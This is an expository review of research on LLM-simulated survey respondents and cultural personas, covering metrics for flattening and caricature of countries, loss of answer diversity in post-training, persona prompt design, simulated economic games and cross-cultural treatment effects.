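The usual scores can miss flattening or caricature of whole countries. A distance such as total variation measures how far simulated Kenyans are from real Kenyans and simulated Germans from real Germans, but not whether the simulated Kenyans and Germans differ from each other as much as the real ones do. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a measure for that.

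They first average the countries' splits of answers to a question, giving each country equal weight. They then measure how far each country lies from this average with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*D*(*p*, *r*) = *H*((*p* + *r*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*r*))/2

Here *p* and *r* are two splits of answers and *H* is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is higher the more evenly the answers are divided. *D* is 0 if the two splits are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The mean of *D* over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence (CD), and the score is

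Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) = CD of the simulation / CD of real people

A CDP below 100% means the countries are too similar, and one above 100% means they are too different. The invented example below has two countries and one yes-or-no question.

| | Country A, "yes" | Country B, "yes" | CD | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 0.0073 | 100% |
| Difference halved | 55% | 45% | 0.0018 | 25% |
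| Difference doubled | 70% | 30% | 0.0303 | 415% |
| Countries swapped | 40% | 60% | 0.0073 | 100% |
| Everyone gives the majority answer | 100% | 0% | 0.3113 | about 4,300% |

The CDP score grows roughly with the square of the difference between countries, so it overstates any exaggeration of that difference. A CDP of 25% means that the differences are about half their real size, and a CDP of 400% means that they are about twice their real size.

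Chae and colleagues simulated 300 people per country with Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen3.5 27B and Llama 2 13B. The simulated people answered six WVS questions for six countries and a 50-item personality test for three. The simplest method used Tao and colleagues' prompt, which names only the country. A second method expanded one-line character sketches into profiles. A third, modelled on the DeepPersona system, filled in a long template with education, income, personality, religion, politics and hobbies.

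The results for Qwen3.5 27B on the WVS questions show this pattern. The error is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each simulated country's answers and the real country's answers.

| Persona method | Error | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% |
| Expanded character sketch | 0.123 | 61% |
| DeepPersona-style template | 0.085 | 27% |

The template is the best method by the usual standard, with the smallest error in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. But it flattened the differences between countries the most in all eight, with a CDP of 14% to 59%, compared with 184% to 501% for prompts that named only the country. By the square rule, the template shrank the differences to about 40% to 80% of their real size, while the country-only prompts exaggerated them to about 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size.

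The usual error measure can miss flattening because the real differences between countries are small compared with models' errors. When Chae and colleagues took the real WVS data and gave every country the average split across all six, the error was only 9.3% of the median error in their simulations. A simulator that reproduced only this average could therefore look excellent without containing any information specific to any country.

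The two extremes probably have different causes. With the plain prompt, all 300 simulated Kenyans received identical instructions, so they could differ only by chance. If most of them gave the same answer, this flattening within Kenya would itself push Kenya away from the other countries and produce the caricature between them, as in the last row of the example. With the template, Chae and colleagues drew religion, politics and the other traits from the same lists for every country. A simulated Kenyan was therefore as likely to be secular as a simulated Australian, so some of the flattening comes from this sampling and not from the models.

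As the swapped row in the example shows, CDP also ignores direction. A simulation that swapped the opinions of Kenyans and Germans would score 100%. Researchers therefore also need to check the order of the countries. The measure requires human data for the same countries and questions, and all the prompts were in English. Still, CDP can expose an error that a single accuracy score would hide.

The CDP results also help reconcile two studies of persona detail. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that longer descriptions made personas less distinct from each other in the models' internal representations and in their behaviour. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) concluded that more detailed and realistic profiles bring the distribution of simulated personalities closer to the human one. Both can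 be true, because the template brought each simulated country closer to the real one while making the countries more alike. Less distinct personas can even be an improvement if they were caricatures to begin with. But *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* also attributes most known faults of simulated personalities, including bias and lack of diversity, to insufficient detail. This goes too far, since details that aren't specific to the country can themselves introduce faults.

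A plain country prompt can shrink the differences between countries instead of exaggerating them. Sukiennik and colleagues found that such prompts pulled models' answers for different countries towards a global average, and Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, found something similar for moral judgement. He gave a 36-item questionnaire about moral concerns, such as care, loyalty, authority and purity, to small and large versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each model answered 50 times for each of 19 countries. People's answers differed most between countries on authority, loyalty and purity, but Llama 3.1 8B's answers hardly differed between countries on authority and loyalty.

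Mistral 7B's country averages were more spread out than those of Llama 3.1 8B, but the differences between countries were statistically significant on only two of the 36 items, so much of the spread may have been noise. For Qwen2.5 7B, the differences were significant on 34 items. This doesn't show that Qwen's simulated countries are realistic, because even tiny differences become significant when a model hardly varies its answers.

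Münker also reports how far each model's answers were from those of real people. Qwen2.5 7B was closest, with an average gap of 0.817 points, compared with 1.143 for the ten times larger Qwen2.5 72B. The fit was worst for Japan, where the gap averaged 2.970 points and was 4.335 for Llama 3.3 70B. But two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4 points, so something is wrong with at least some of these figures, and the poor fit for Japan needs confirmation.

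### Spread lost in post-training

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) studied when a model's answers lose their variety. She measured this with the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones, averaged over countries and questions. A ratio of 1 is ideal. She used 10,000 real answers to six WVS questions from 12 countries. For each respondent, she gave a model a persona of about 60 words that included age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, involvement in community life, and rough positions on the two axes of the cultural map.

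Tulu 3 suits this purpose because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, which started from Llama 3.1 70B. Ziaei also trained one of these copies further on WVS answers to other questions. Her Western group is Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The other group is Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

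| Stage | Exact answers predicted | Spread ratio | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained copy, trained further on WVS answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

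Half of the spread disappears in the first stage, instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses. The gap between Western and other countries also opens at this stage. Training on human preferences, which is often blamed for the loss, comes next, and the ratio rises slightly during it. Survey training made the model more accurate but flattened its answers further, with ratios of 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.87 for Great Britain.

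Accuracy is a poor measure of flattening, because always giving each country's most common answer would be right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the 16 models Ziaei tested, but would show no variation within a country. The survey-trained model moved towards giving the most common answer. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, both it and GPT-4o answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. Real Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale where 1 means "never" and 10 means "always". A developer who used these personas to test how an assistant handles domestic violence would never encounter a simulated user who thinks it acceptable.

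In the main test, each model gave only its most probable answer to each persona. Even a perfect model would therefore have a spread ratio below 1, because people with the same persona disagree. The same limit applies to conventional statistical models. Ziaei estimated from the full survey data that a model that always predicted the average answer of people with a given persona would have a spread ratio of about 0.31. By that standard, the ratio of 0.59 is too high, even though it is below 1.

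For Australia, the benchmark is 0.35 and the survey-trained model scored 0.79, so different types of simulated Australians varied about twice as much as their personas justify. For Nigeria, the benchmark is 0.31 and the model scored 0.11, so it gave nearly the same answers for Nigerians whose personas should have set them apart. The model may have caricatured the types of people within Australia and flattened them within Nigeria. The benchmark is only approximate, because choosing the most likely answer can erase or magnify small differences between personas.

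Random sampling did little to restore the spread of answers in two survey-trained models that Ziaei tested. She raised the temperature from 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer, to 1, where it draws answers according to its own probabilities. Tulu changed only 3.7% of its answers, and its ratio went from 0.50 to 0.51. For Qwen3.5 9B, the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the distance to the real splits didn't improve. This shows that both models put almost all their probability on one answer to questions on which real people disagree.

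She didn't repeat this test on the copies of Tulu before survey training, so the fall from 1.22 to 0.59 describes only their most probable answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) provides some evidence about sampled answers. It drew ten answers to each of 200 general questions from Qwen3-14B at temperature 1, and the average number of distinct answers fell from 9.26 before post-training to 3.58 after. The questions were factual and used no personas. The study also grouped answers by shared wording, so part of the loss may reflect phrasing rather than opinion.

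Other models lost different amounts. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for Tulu's first stage, so how a model is trained seems to affect how much it loses. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 mini had a ratio of 0.65 and Gemma 4 31B had 0.69. The gap between Western and other countries appeared in every post-trained model except the Qwen3.5 9B family, where it was small.

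Attempts to restore the spread had side effects. Ziaei told GPT-4o to answer as one randomly drawn person who fits the profile, rather than as the typical one. The ratio of simulated to real spread rose from 0.61 to 0.68, but accuracy fell by six points. Asking GPT-4o for the percentage of people likely to give each answer, and then drawing an answer from those percentages, gave almost exactly the right spread on the question about wife-beating. But it produced twice the real spread on the importance of family, about which nearly everyone agrees, and pushed the overall ratio past 1, to 1.34.

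She also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5 9B, rewarding each answer in proportion to how common it was among real people in that country. The ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21 because this reward, unlike the penalty in pretraining, is highest when the model always gives the majority answer. If 70% of people say "yes" and 30% say "no", a "yes" gets a reward of 1 and a "no" gets 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Matching the real split then gets 0.83 on average, while always saying "yes" gets 1.

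Base models keep the most variety, but a ratio of 1.22 means too much spread, and some of it is noise, so the extra variety doesn't show that they are better simulators. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave base and instruction-tuned models descriptions of invented people and situations and sampled 200 responses to each. The instruction-tuned models' responses varied less than people's. The base models gave many more invalid answers, and their valid ones were so unstable that, according to the study, little should be read into them.

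Hu and colleagues found that base models were more accurate on questions that divide people, while instruction-tuned models were more accurate on questions where people mostly agree. Part of this pattern may be automatic, because a model that spreads its predictions widely will be close to the truth whenever opinion is evenly divided.

The fullest comparison is *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025, *Sociological Methods & Research*), which tested six open models with and without post-training. Its results were also mixed, with neither version better for every purpose. Earlier work reviewed in the paper suggests this is because post-training makes a model easier to steer into a role, but also makes its output less varied and leads to refusals, which can depend on the demographic details in the prompt.

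For cultural alignment, the choice between a base model and an instruction-tuned one probably depends on the test. A base model's varied answers may help in a persona survey if a developer can check them against real people's answers. A simulated user has to stay in role and respond to an assistant over many turns, which is difficult for a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions.

### What compression leaves intact

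A simulation with too little spread can still contain useful information about where people disagree. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure* (September 2026), Powdthavee had six recent models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 WVS respondents from 66 countries and territories, based on a long profile of each respondent's circumstances and attitudes. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Plus.

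Within income groups, the standard deviation of real answers averaged 2.17 on a ten-point scale. The models' predictions had less spread, from 24% less for Gemini to 60% less for GPT. Some narrowing was inevitable because the prompt asked how the person "would most likely answer". Powdthavee collected only one prediction per person and left the temperature at each provider's default, so the differences between models are uncertain.

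Among real people, life satisfaction varies more within poor groups than within better-off ones. To see whether the models reproduced this despite the compression, Powdthavee divided each model's spread in each income group by the average for that model, and did the same for the human answers. In the lowest income group, human answers were 45% more spread out than the human average, and Claude's predictions were 58% more spread out than Claude's average. In the seventh of the ten groups, the spreads were 15% and 17% below those averages. All six models showed the same broad pattern, and they also correctly predicted more variation among unemployed people and those with less education.

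When Powdthavee removed the stated income from 2,000 profiles, the pattern in Claude's predictions barely changed, evidently because details such as occupation and hardship carry much of the same information.

This is evidence against the view that flattened simulations are useless, and it comes from much newer models than those used in most work on flattening. A developer could use such a simulation to decide which groups to interview first, because their members are likely to disagree most. The developer couldn't use it to estimate the share of people who are very dissatisfied, because the models often got that share wrong. The pattern was also less accurate for single countries. Simulated rankings of countries by how strongly the spread depends on income had correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 with the real ranking, after Powdthavee excluded Iraq, whose data were anomalous.

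The same models also slightly exaggerated the link between income and life satisfaction. Each step up the income scale went with 0.217 more points of life satisfaction in the real data and 0.239 to 0.284 more in the simulations, which is 10% to 31% higher. The simulated people were too alike within each income group, and the groups were a little too far apart. Current models can therefore still flatten and caricature groups at the same time, at least when they give one best guess per person.

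### Prompts that reduce stereotyping

Developers can change how they describe a persona more easily than how a model was trained. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of describing a persona on five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and 32B, and Gemma 3 27B. Each prompt addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), told it to think of such a person, or presented the identity as answers in an interview. Each also signaled the identity with a plain label, survey-style categories, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

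Lutz and colleagues had five models write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. They then counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas. Typical marked words were "resilience" for Black personas, "heritage" for most non-White personas and "faith" for Middle-Eastern personas. Presenting personas through interviews and surnames produced the fewest marked words in all five models and generally more varied text. It also nearly stopped Hispanic personas from switching to other languages when the prompt was in English.

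The gain in survey answers was smaller. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the average Wasserstein distance between its answers and those of real Americans was 0.14 when the prompt addressed it directly with a plain label, and 0.12 in the interview format. Using surnames did not improve that model's answers. A prompt that removes clichés from a persona's self-description therefore doesn't necessarily make its opinions more accurate.

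Larger models did worse. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were further from the real answers than random guessing. Llama 3.3 70B was good at identifying the majority's answer, but in 88% of cases it gave more than 99.9% probability to a single option. This flattens the group by assigning the majority's opinion to everyone in it.

Lutz and colleagues had no self-descriptions from real people to compare with the simulated ones. They assumed that good simulated self-descriptions shouldn't differ by race or gender. This is a reasonable guard against stereotypes, but it would also penalize a model for reproducing any real differences in how groups describe themselves. The problem matters more for cultures. A simulated Nigerian who never mentions family or religion may be less stereotypical than the usual persona but also less like many Nigerians.

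Surnames can also mislead. The models sometimes treated surnames common among Black Americans as French, and described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. A Nigerian surname often suggests an ethnic group and a religion as well as a nationality, so a developer who used only a few common names could end up simulating only the Yoruba or only the Igbo. The interview format avoids this problem because the persona's answers can state the nationality without a name.

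## Simulated cultures in economic games and experiments

A simulated Nigerian may answer survey questions about duty and generosity as real Nigerians do, but still behave unlike them when dividing money or reacting to an argument. Researchers test this with economic games, where choices have a cost, and with experiments. In an experiment, randomly assigned groups see different material, such as two versions of a news story. The resulting difference in their responses is the treatment effect.

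Two games are common in this work. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then both get nothing. A purely selfish player would give nothing in the dictator game and accept any offer above zero in the ultimatum game. Real people often give something and reject some offers above zero, and their choices differ considerably between societies.

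### Synthetic members of six small-scale societies

*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) simulated both games for the Hadza of Tanzania, the Orma of Kenya, the Tsimané of Bolivia, the Machiguenga of Peru, the Aché of Paraguay, and the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The paper calls the simulated players synthetic cultural agents.

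To build a persona, González Bonorino and colleagues' software searched Google for what characterises the group and copied the text of the top results. It selected the most relevant passages, and GPT-4 condensed them into a profile of the group's lifestyle, economy, kinship and values. GPT-3.5 was then given the profile and told to answer as a representative member of the tribe. The sources on the Hadza included Wikipedia, National Geographic and a blog post. The researchers acknowledge that WEIRD people wrote most of this material, so the personas may express an outsider's idea of the group.

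In the dictator game, each persona had $10, which stood for a day's work, and answered yes or no to giving away each share of it from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10%. The researchers asked each question 100 times. The personas said yes in only 178 of 6,600 answers. The simulated Orma agreed to an equal split 4 times in 100, although half is the most common gift among real Orma.

The simulated players said yes most often to giving nothing, but the differences between groups don't match the field data. The simulated Tsimané agreed to give nothing 21 times and the simulated Hadza 7 times. In the field, the Tsimané most often gave half, while the most common Hadza gift was between 0% and 10%. The simulated Yanomami said no to almost every question. González Bonorino and colleagues describe them as closest to pure self-interest because they offered so little, but a selfish dictator would agree to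 give nothing, and the simulated Yanomami did so only once in 100 times.

In the ultimatum game, the simulated players turned down far more money than real ones.

| Society | Most common real offer | Real rejections, all offers | Simulated rejections, offers of 10–30% | Simulated rejections, offer of the whole sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 50% | 0% | 73% | 31% |
| Hadza | 30% | 24% | 77% | 17% |
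| Machiguenga | 15% | 4.8% | 54% | 39% |
| Orma | 30% | 4% | 72% | 42% |
| Tsimané | 25% | 0% | 68% | 44% |
| Yanomami | no data | no data | 91% | 62% |

The simulation got one pattern right. Of the five societies with field data, the Hadza rejected the most offers, and the simulated Hadza rejected the most low offers. But the difference between them and the simulated Tsimané could easily be chance (p = 0.21), although the study's text describes it as significant. The simulated Machiguenga were the most willing to offer 60%, even though the real Machiguenga made the lowest offers.

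One simulated Hadza refused an offer of $6 out of $10 because accepting more than the proposer kept would violate Hadza egalitarianism. The persona treated a value in its profile as a rule for every situation. Real Hadza also have a strong sharing ethic, but they give little to an anonymous partner in the dictator game, which no one could have inferred from a profile that stresses sharing.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably turn down free money less often. But González Bonorino and colleagues report comparable results with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as players.

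The field studies date from 2000 to 2008, so GPT-3.5's training data may have covered them, and the web search could also have found them. The researchers didn't test for this. The poor fit suggests that the model wasn't reproducing published figures, but it may still have learned of the Hadza's readiness to reject low offers from an account of the original games. Only the Yanomami results avoid this concern, but there are no field results to compare them with. González Bonorino and colleagues rightly propose simulating an unstudied group first and then playing the games with its members.

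### A news article in 15 countries

Bos and colleagues (2020) had participants read an article that predicted an economic downturn. One version was neutral, and the others blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the article and how willing they were to act on it. In *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer as each of 7,286 participants from 14 European countries and Israel. The prompt gave each person's demographic details and how disadvantaged they felt.

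Kwok and colleagues fitted the same regressions to the real and simulated answers and checked how often the coefficients had the same sign. The country coefficients show whether people in a country were more or less persuaded or mobilised than average, whichever version they read. The other coefficients measure the effects of the blame, feeling disadvantaged, and combinations of these.

| English prompt | Same sign, country coefficients | Same sign, other coefficients |
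|---|---|---|
| Country left out | 51% | 62% |
| Country named | 70% | 64% |

Naming the country therefore helped GPT-3.5 with differences between countries, but hardly at all with the effects of the article. Also prompting each persona in its native language made the results worse, with agreement on the country coefficients no better than chance. Assigning each country a random language did about as badly, but assigning languages at random to individuals did little harm. The prompt language evidently shifts every persona's answers in a direction that has little to do with the country.

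The simulated effects also differed greatly in size from the human ones, even when their signs agreed. GPT-3.5 exaggerated the article's effects. On a seven-point scale, blaming politicians raised persuasion by 0.07 points among people and 0.57 in the simulation, while blaming immigrants lowered it by 0.11 among people and 0.75 in the simulation. GPT-3.5 understated the differences between countries. Real Greeks were 1.11 points more persuaded than average, but simulated Greeks only 0.22.

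The study included no coefficient that let the effect of blame differ between countries, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5's responses reflected the possibility that blaming immigrants might work in one country and backfire in another.

### Emotional responses to red tape

A small pilot study does compare an effect across cultures. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, simulated people in Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China who faced pointless paperwork and delays at a university. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max each played 200 personas per region, with prompts in the local official language. Each persona had a profession, a family background and cultural values drawn around the region's Hofstede scores.

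The human data came from earlier experiments in which software inferred participants' emotions from their faces. Germans mainly showed anger, frustration and confusion, while people in mainland China mainly showed fear, surprise and anger. Ni and colleagues compared each model's top three emotions with the human top three, dividing the number of shared emotions by the number of different emotions across the two lists. One shared emotion gives a score of 1/5, or 0.20.

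GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored a perfect 1.00 for Germany, but GPT-4o did so even without a persona or cultural information, so its default reaction already resembled the German one. For mainland China, no model scored above 0.20 with the cultural information, and none put fear in its top three. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.42 to 0.10 when it received that information.

Red tape also affected people's emotions to different degrees, most in Germany, moderately in mainland China and not noticeably in Hong Kong. GPT-5 partly reproduced this pattern. With cultural information, its rate of significant changes fell from 0.50 to 0.12 for Hong Kong and stayed at 0.56 for Germany. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 0 matched the Hong Kong result, but only because the model showed no significant changes anywhere, including for Germany.

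This evidence is thin because it rests on one scenario. The comparison is also uneven because it sets the models' self-reports against emotions that software inferred from people's faces. A person whose face the software classifies as fearful might report feeling annoyed.

### Large replications of mostly Western experiments

Simulations look much better in studies that cover many experiments within one country. Anthis and colleagues cite 70 American survey experiments as evidence for simulation, and these have since appeared in *Nature*, in Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026). The experiments cover 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a representative range of Americans under each condition, then compared the average answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using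 Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects.

However, GPT-4 estimated the effects at roughly twice their real size, according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. Correlations were lower in 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once, but still comparable to those of pooled experts.

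Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced up to 81% of main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. If half of the effects a researcher tests are real, these rates imply that 0.81/(0.81 + 0.83), or 49%, of the significant simulated effects are real, so a significant simulated result would be almost no evidence that an effect is real.

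That calculation is a little harsh, because both rates are the highest for any of the models and some of the human experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect. But a simulator that produces effects nearly everywhere is a particular problem for cultural comparisons, because it would also produce one in a place like Hong Kong, where people barely reacted. Hullman and colleagues report that the models also did much worse on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, where the share of main effects they reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

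Some evidence suggests that language models predict experimental results less accurately outside the West. *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2024) had GPT-4 predict the outcomes of 319 published field experiments. The model was right about 78% of the time, according to the summary in *Simulating Public Opinion*, but did worse on studies of gender and of non-Western settings.

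### Published results in the training data

A model trained on text about an experiment can reproduce its result without being able to predict the result of a new one. Bos and colleagues were surprised to find that blaming immigrants made an article less persuasive, and Kwok and colleagues were impressed that GPT-3.5 reproduced this finding. But the finding had been in print since 2020, so GPT-3.5 may have reproduced it from training data rather than from insight into readers.

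The best answer to this worry comes from Ashokkumar and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's predictions remained highly correlated with the real effects in studies that had not been published or posted by the end of its training data. Such checks are rare. Hullman and colleagues note that, of 53 simulation studies reviewed by Anthis and colleagues, only the earlier version of Ashokkumar and colleagues' study compared a model's predictions with human forecasts on new scenarios.

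Researchers can also change the facts in the prompt to test whether models use them. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), four models estimated public perceptions in 125 countries from data about each country. When the researchers reversed the figures for people's own willingness to act, all four models' errors grew, from 13.2 to 18.5 percentage points for GPT and from 5.4 to 6.2 for Claude. The models were therefore using the figures and not only recalling what they had learned about each country, although Claude's error grew so little that it may have relied partly on recall.

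Fewer experiments also remain that models have not been trained on. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) used 63 studies from Cui and colleagues' collection as training data, so those studies can no longer fairly test that model.

### The direction of an effect and its variation between cultures

A simulator that predicts new American experiments well may still be no use for a cultural test. In the invented example below, a developer tries two additions to an assistant's advice for the eldest child with the job offer abroad. The figures show how much each addition raises users' satisfaction on a ten-point scale.

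| Addition to the advice | Real, country A | Real, country B | Simulated, country A | Simulated, country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the parents' wishes | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Sets out the career benefits | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The simulation predicts the direction of all four effects correctly. Averaged over the countries, it also ranks the two additions correctly and doubles the size of both effects, much as GPT-4 did with the American experiments. But it would lead the developer to acknowledge the parents' wishes in country B, where describing the career benefits works three times as well.

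What the developer needs is the difference between the countries' effects:

(treated − control in A) − (treated − control in B)

For the parents' wishes, this is 0.8 among real people and 0 in the simulation. The formula cancels errors that shift all answers from one country by the same amount and errors that inflate a treatment's effect equally in both countries. It leaves only errors specific to one treatment in one country, which experiments in a single country can't reveal.

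Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested LLM estimates of treatment effects in 62 countries. Their main data come from an experiment in which 59,508 people saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Participants then reported their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and could do a task to have up to eight trees planted. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated each participant.

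On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly more than the 23 to 24 points for simple regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. These estimates were not much more accurate in countries where the models' answers were more accurate (the correlation was 0.10). Matching a country's survey answers is therefore poor evidence that a simulator can predict how people there will respond to a treatment.

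When Li and Ji added the answers of six similar people from the same country to each prompt, the simulated answers became more accurate, but the simulated effects became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error for tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

One cause seems to be that the simulated people acted on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. Belief in climate change correlated with tree planting at only 0.11 among real participants, but at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation. The Hadza persona that turned down $6 on principle behaved similarly.

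The correlation of 0.10 may understate the true relationship, because the human effects are noisy too. The experiment had 12 conditions in 62 countries, which leaves about 80 people per condition in each country. If their answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a country's measured effect has a standard error of 30 × √(2/80), or nearly 5 points. All three models were also small, and Li and Ji leave open whether larger or newer ones would do better.

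Because of the same noise, a cultural test needs many human participants. The difference between two countries' effects has twice the variance of a single effect, so measuring it as precisely takes twice as many participants in each country, or four times as many in total.

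## What happens to assigned values when agents interact

Most of the simulated people discussed so far answered alone, so a mistake in one persona couldn't affect the others. When agents interact, each answer becomes part of another agent's prompt. An agent that can fill in a questionnaire as a devout Nigerian may not argue like one, or may do so at first and then give way to the others. A group's views can also become less varied even if no single agent's views change much.

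Real people also hold back opinions around others, change their minds and settle on shared habits, so a simulation in which agents do the same isn't necessarily wrong.

### Whether agents express their assigned values

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built 1,238 personas from real WVS respondents in eight cultural regions. Each persona had its respondent's age, religion, work and other circumstances, as well as a low, middle or high position on each axis of the cultural map. The researchers inferred these positions from the respondent's answers to the ten map items. They also randomly assigned each persona a communication style, which set how persuasive it was and how receptive it was to other views.

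The personas talked in pairs from different cultures, as members of an online group for people in similar work. Farmers, for example, discussed whether a drought-prone region needs limits on irrigation. Messages could be no longer than 30 words, and a conversation averaged about ten turns. After each conversation, the model summarised what each persona had argued and how the discussion might have affected its values. This summary became part of the persona's memory for later conversations. Each persona had about six conversations in total. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma 4 E4B played the personas. The dataset contains 3,895 conversations.

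Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the conversations and judged each persona's values on both axes. The strict measure counted a persona as faithful only if the judge placed it on its assigned side of an axis. The lenient measure also counted personas judged "balanced".

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful in the first two conversations, strict | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
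| Faithful in the first two conversations, lenient | 52.5% | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| Drifted afterwards, strict | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Drifted afterwards, lenient | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

On the strict measure, more than half of the personas expressed the wrong values from the start, and few changed later. A researcher who checked only whether values stayed stable would have found few problems in this society.

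The study's design partly explains the low drift. The prompt at every turn included a reminder that values are "deeply ingrained". The judge saw each persona's profile and rated the early conversations and the whole history in a single response, which may have made the two ratings more alike. The two early conversations also made up about a third of the whole history. The drift figures are therefore weak evidence that language models hold on to values under pressure.

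The failure at the start is more convincing, but its size is uncertain. On 40 conversations, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was only 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed much better with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35). Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate.

They also had no real respondents take part in the same discussions. A judge might not be able to infer a real farmer's position on the cultural map from a few short messages about irrigation. In Yao and colleagues' study, people's questionnaire answers barely predicted which values they ranked higher in concrete situations, so some real people would probably fail this test too.

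### The loss of moderate personas

Personas assigned middle positions did worst. In a regression for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the odds of being unfaithful were about 29 times lower for personas assigned survival values than for those assigned the middle of that axis. Scoring may explain part of this difference. Atif and colleagues define the strict measure only for personas assigned to one end of an axis. If it also counted "balanced" as a failure for personas assigned the middle, those personas could hardly have passed.

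The distribution of values, which doesn't depend on this scoring rule, also shows that the share of moderates fell. At the start, 19.8% of the personas had middle positions on both axes. By the end, the judge put 13.0% of GPT-4o's personas there, 7.7% of Gemini's and 6.6% of Gemma's. The share with both traditional and survival values grew from 10.3% to 18.4% for GPT-4o, 37.2% for Gemini and 39.2% for Gemma. Some rare combinations, such as secular values with survival values, also became more common.

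This shift is in the opposite direction from the self-expression values that models usually favour when they answer the map's questions without a persona. The topics may have caused it, because they included unemployment benefits, automation in shops and the retirement age, and the judge's instructions described survival values as a priority on economic and physical security. A real farmer with moderate values would probably also talk about income when discussing irrigation limits. A comparison with human discussions of the same topics could show how much of the shift comes from the topics and how much from the simulator.

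Communication style had a clearer effect. A persuasive style multiplied the odds of being unfaithful by 3.3 for Gemini and Gemma and by 5.0 for GPT-4o. The researchers assigned styles at random, so differences between respondents can't easily explain the effect. They suspect that a model told to persuade produces generic arguments instead of the persona's own. This looks like a fault of the simulator, although real people also use arguments they don't believe when they want to convince someone.

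Strict faithfulness seemed to improve without the demographic details. When 82 personas received only their assigned values, it was 71% for GPT-4o, 68.3% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. Details such as being a religious farmer in a poor country may lead a model to follow its assumptions about such people rather than the values in the prompt.

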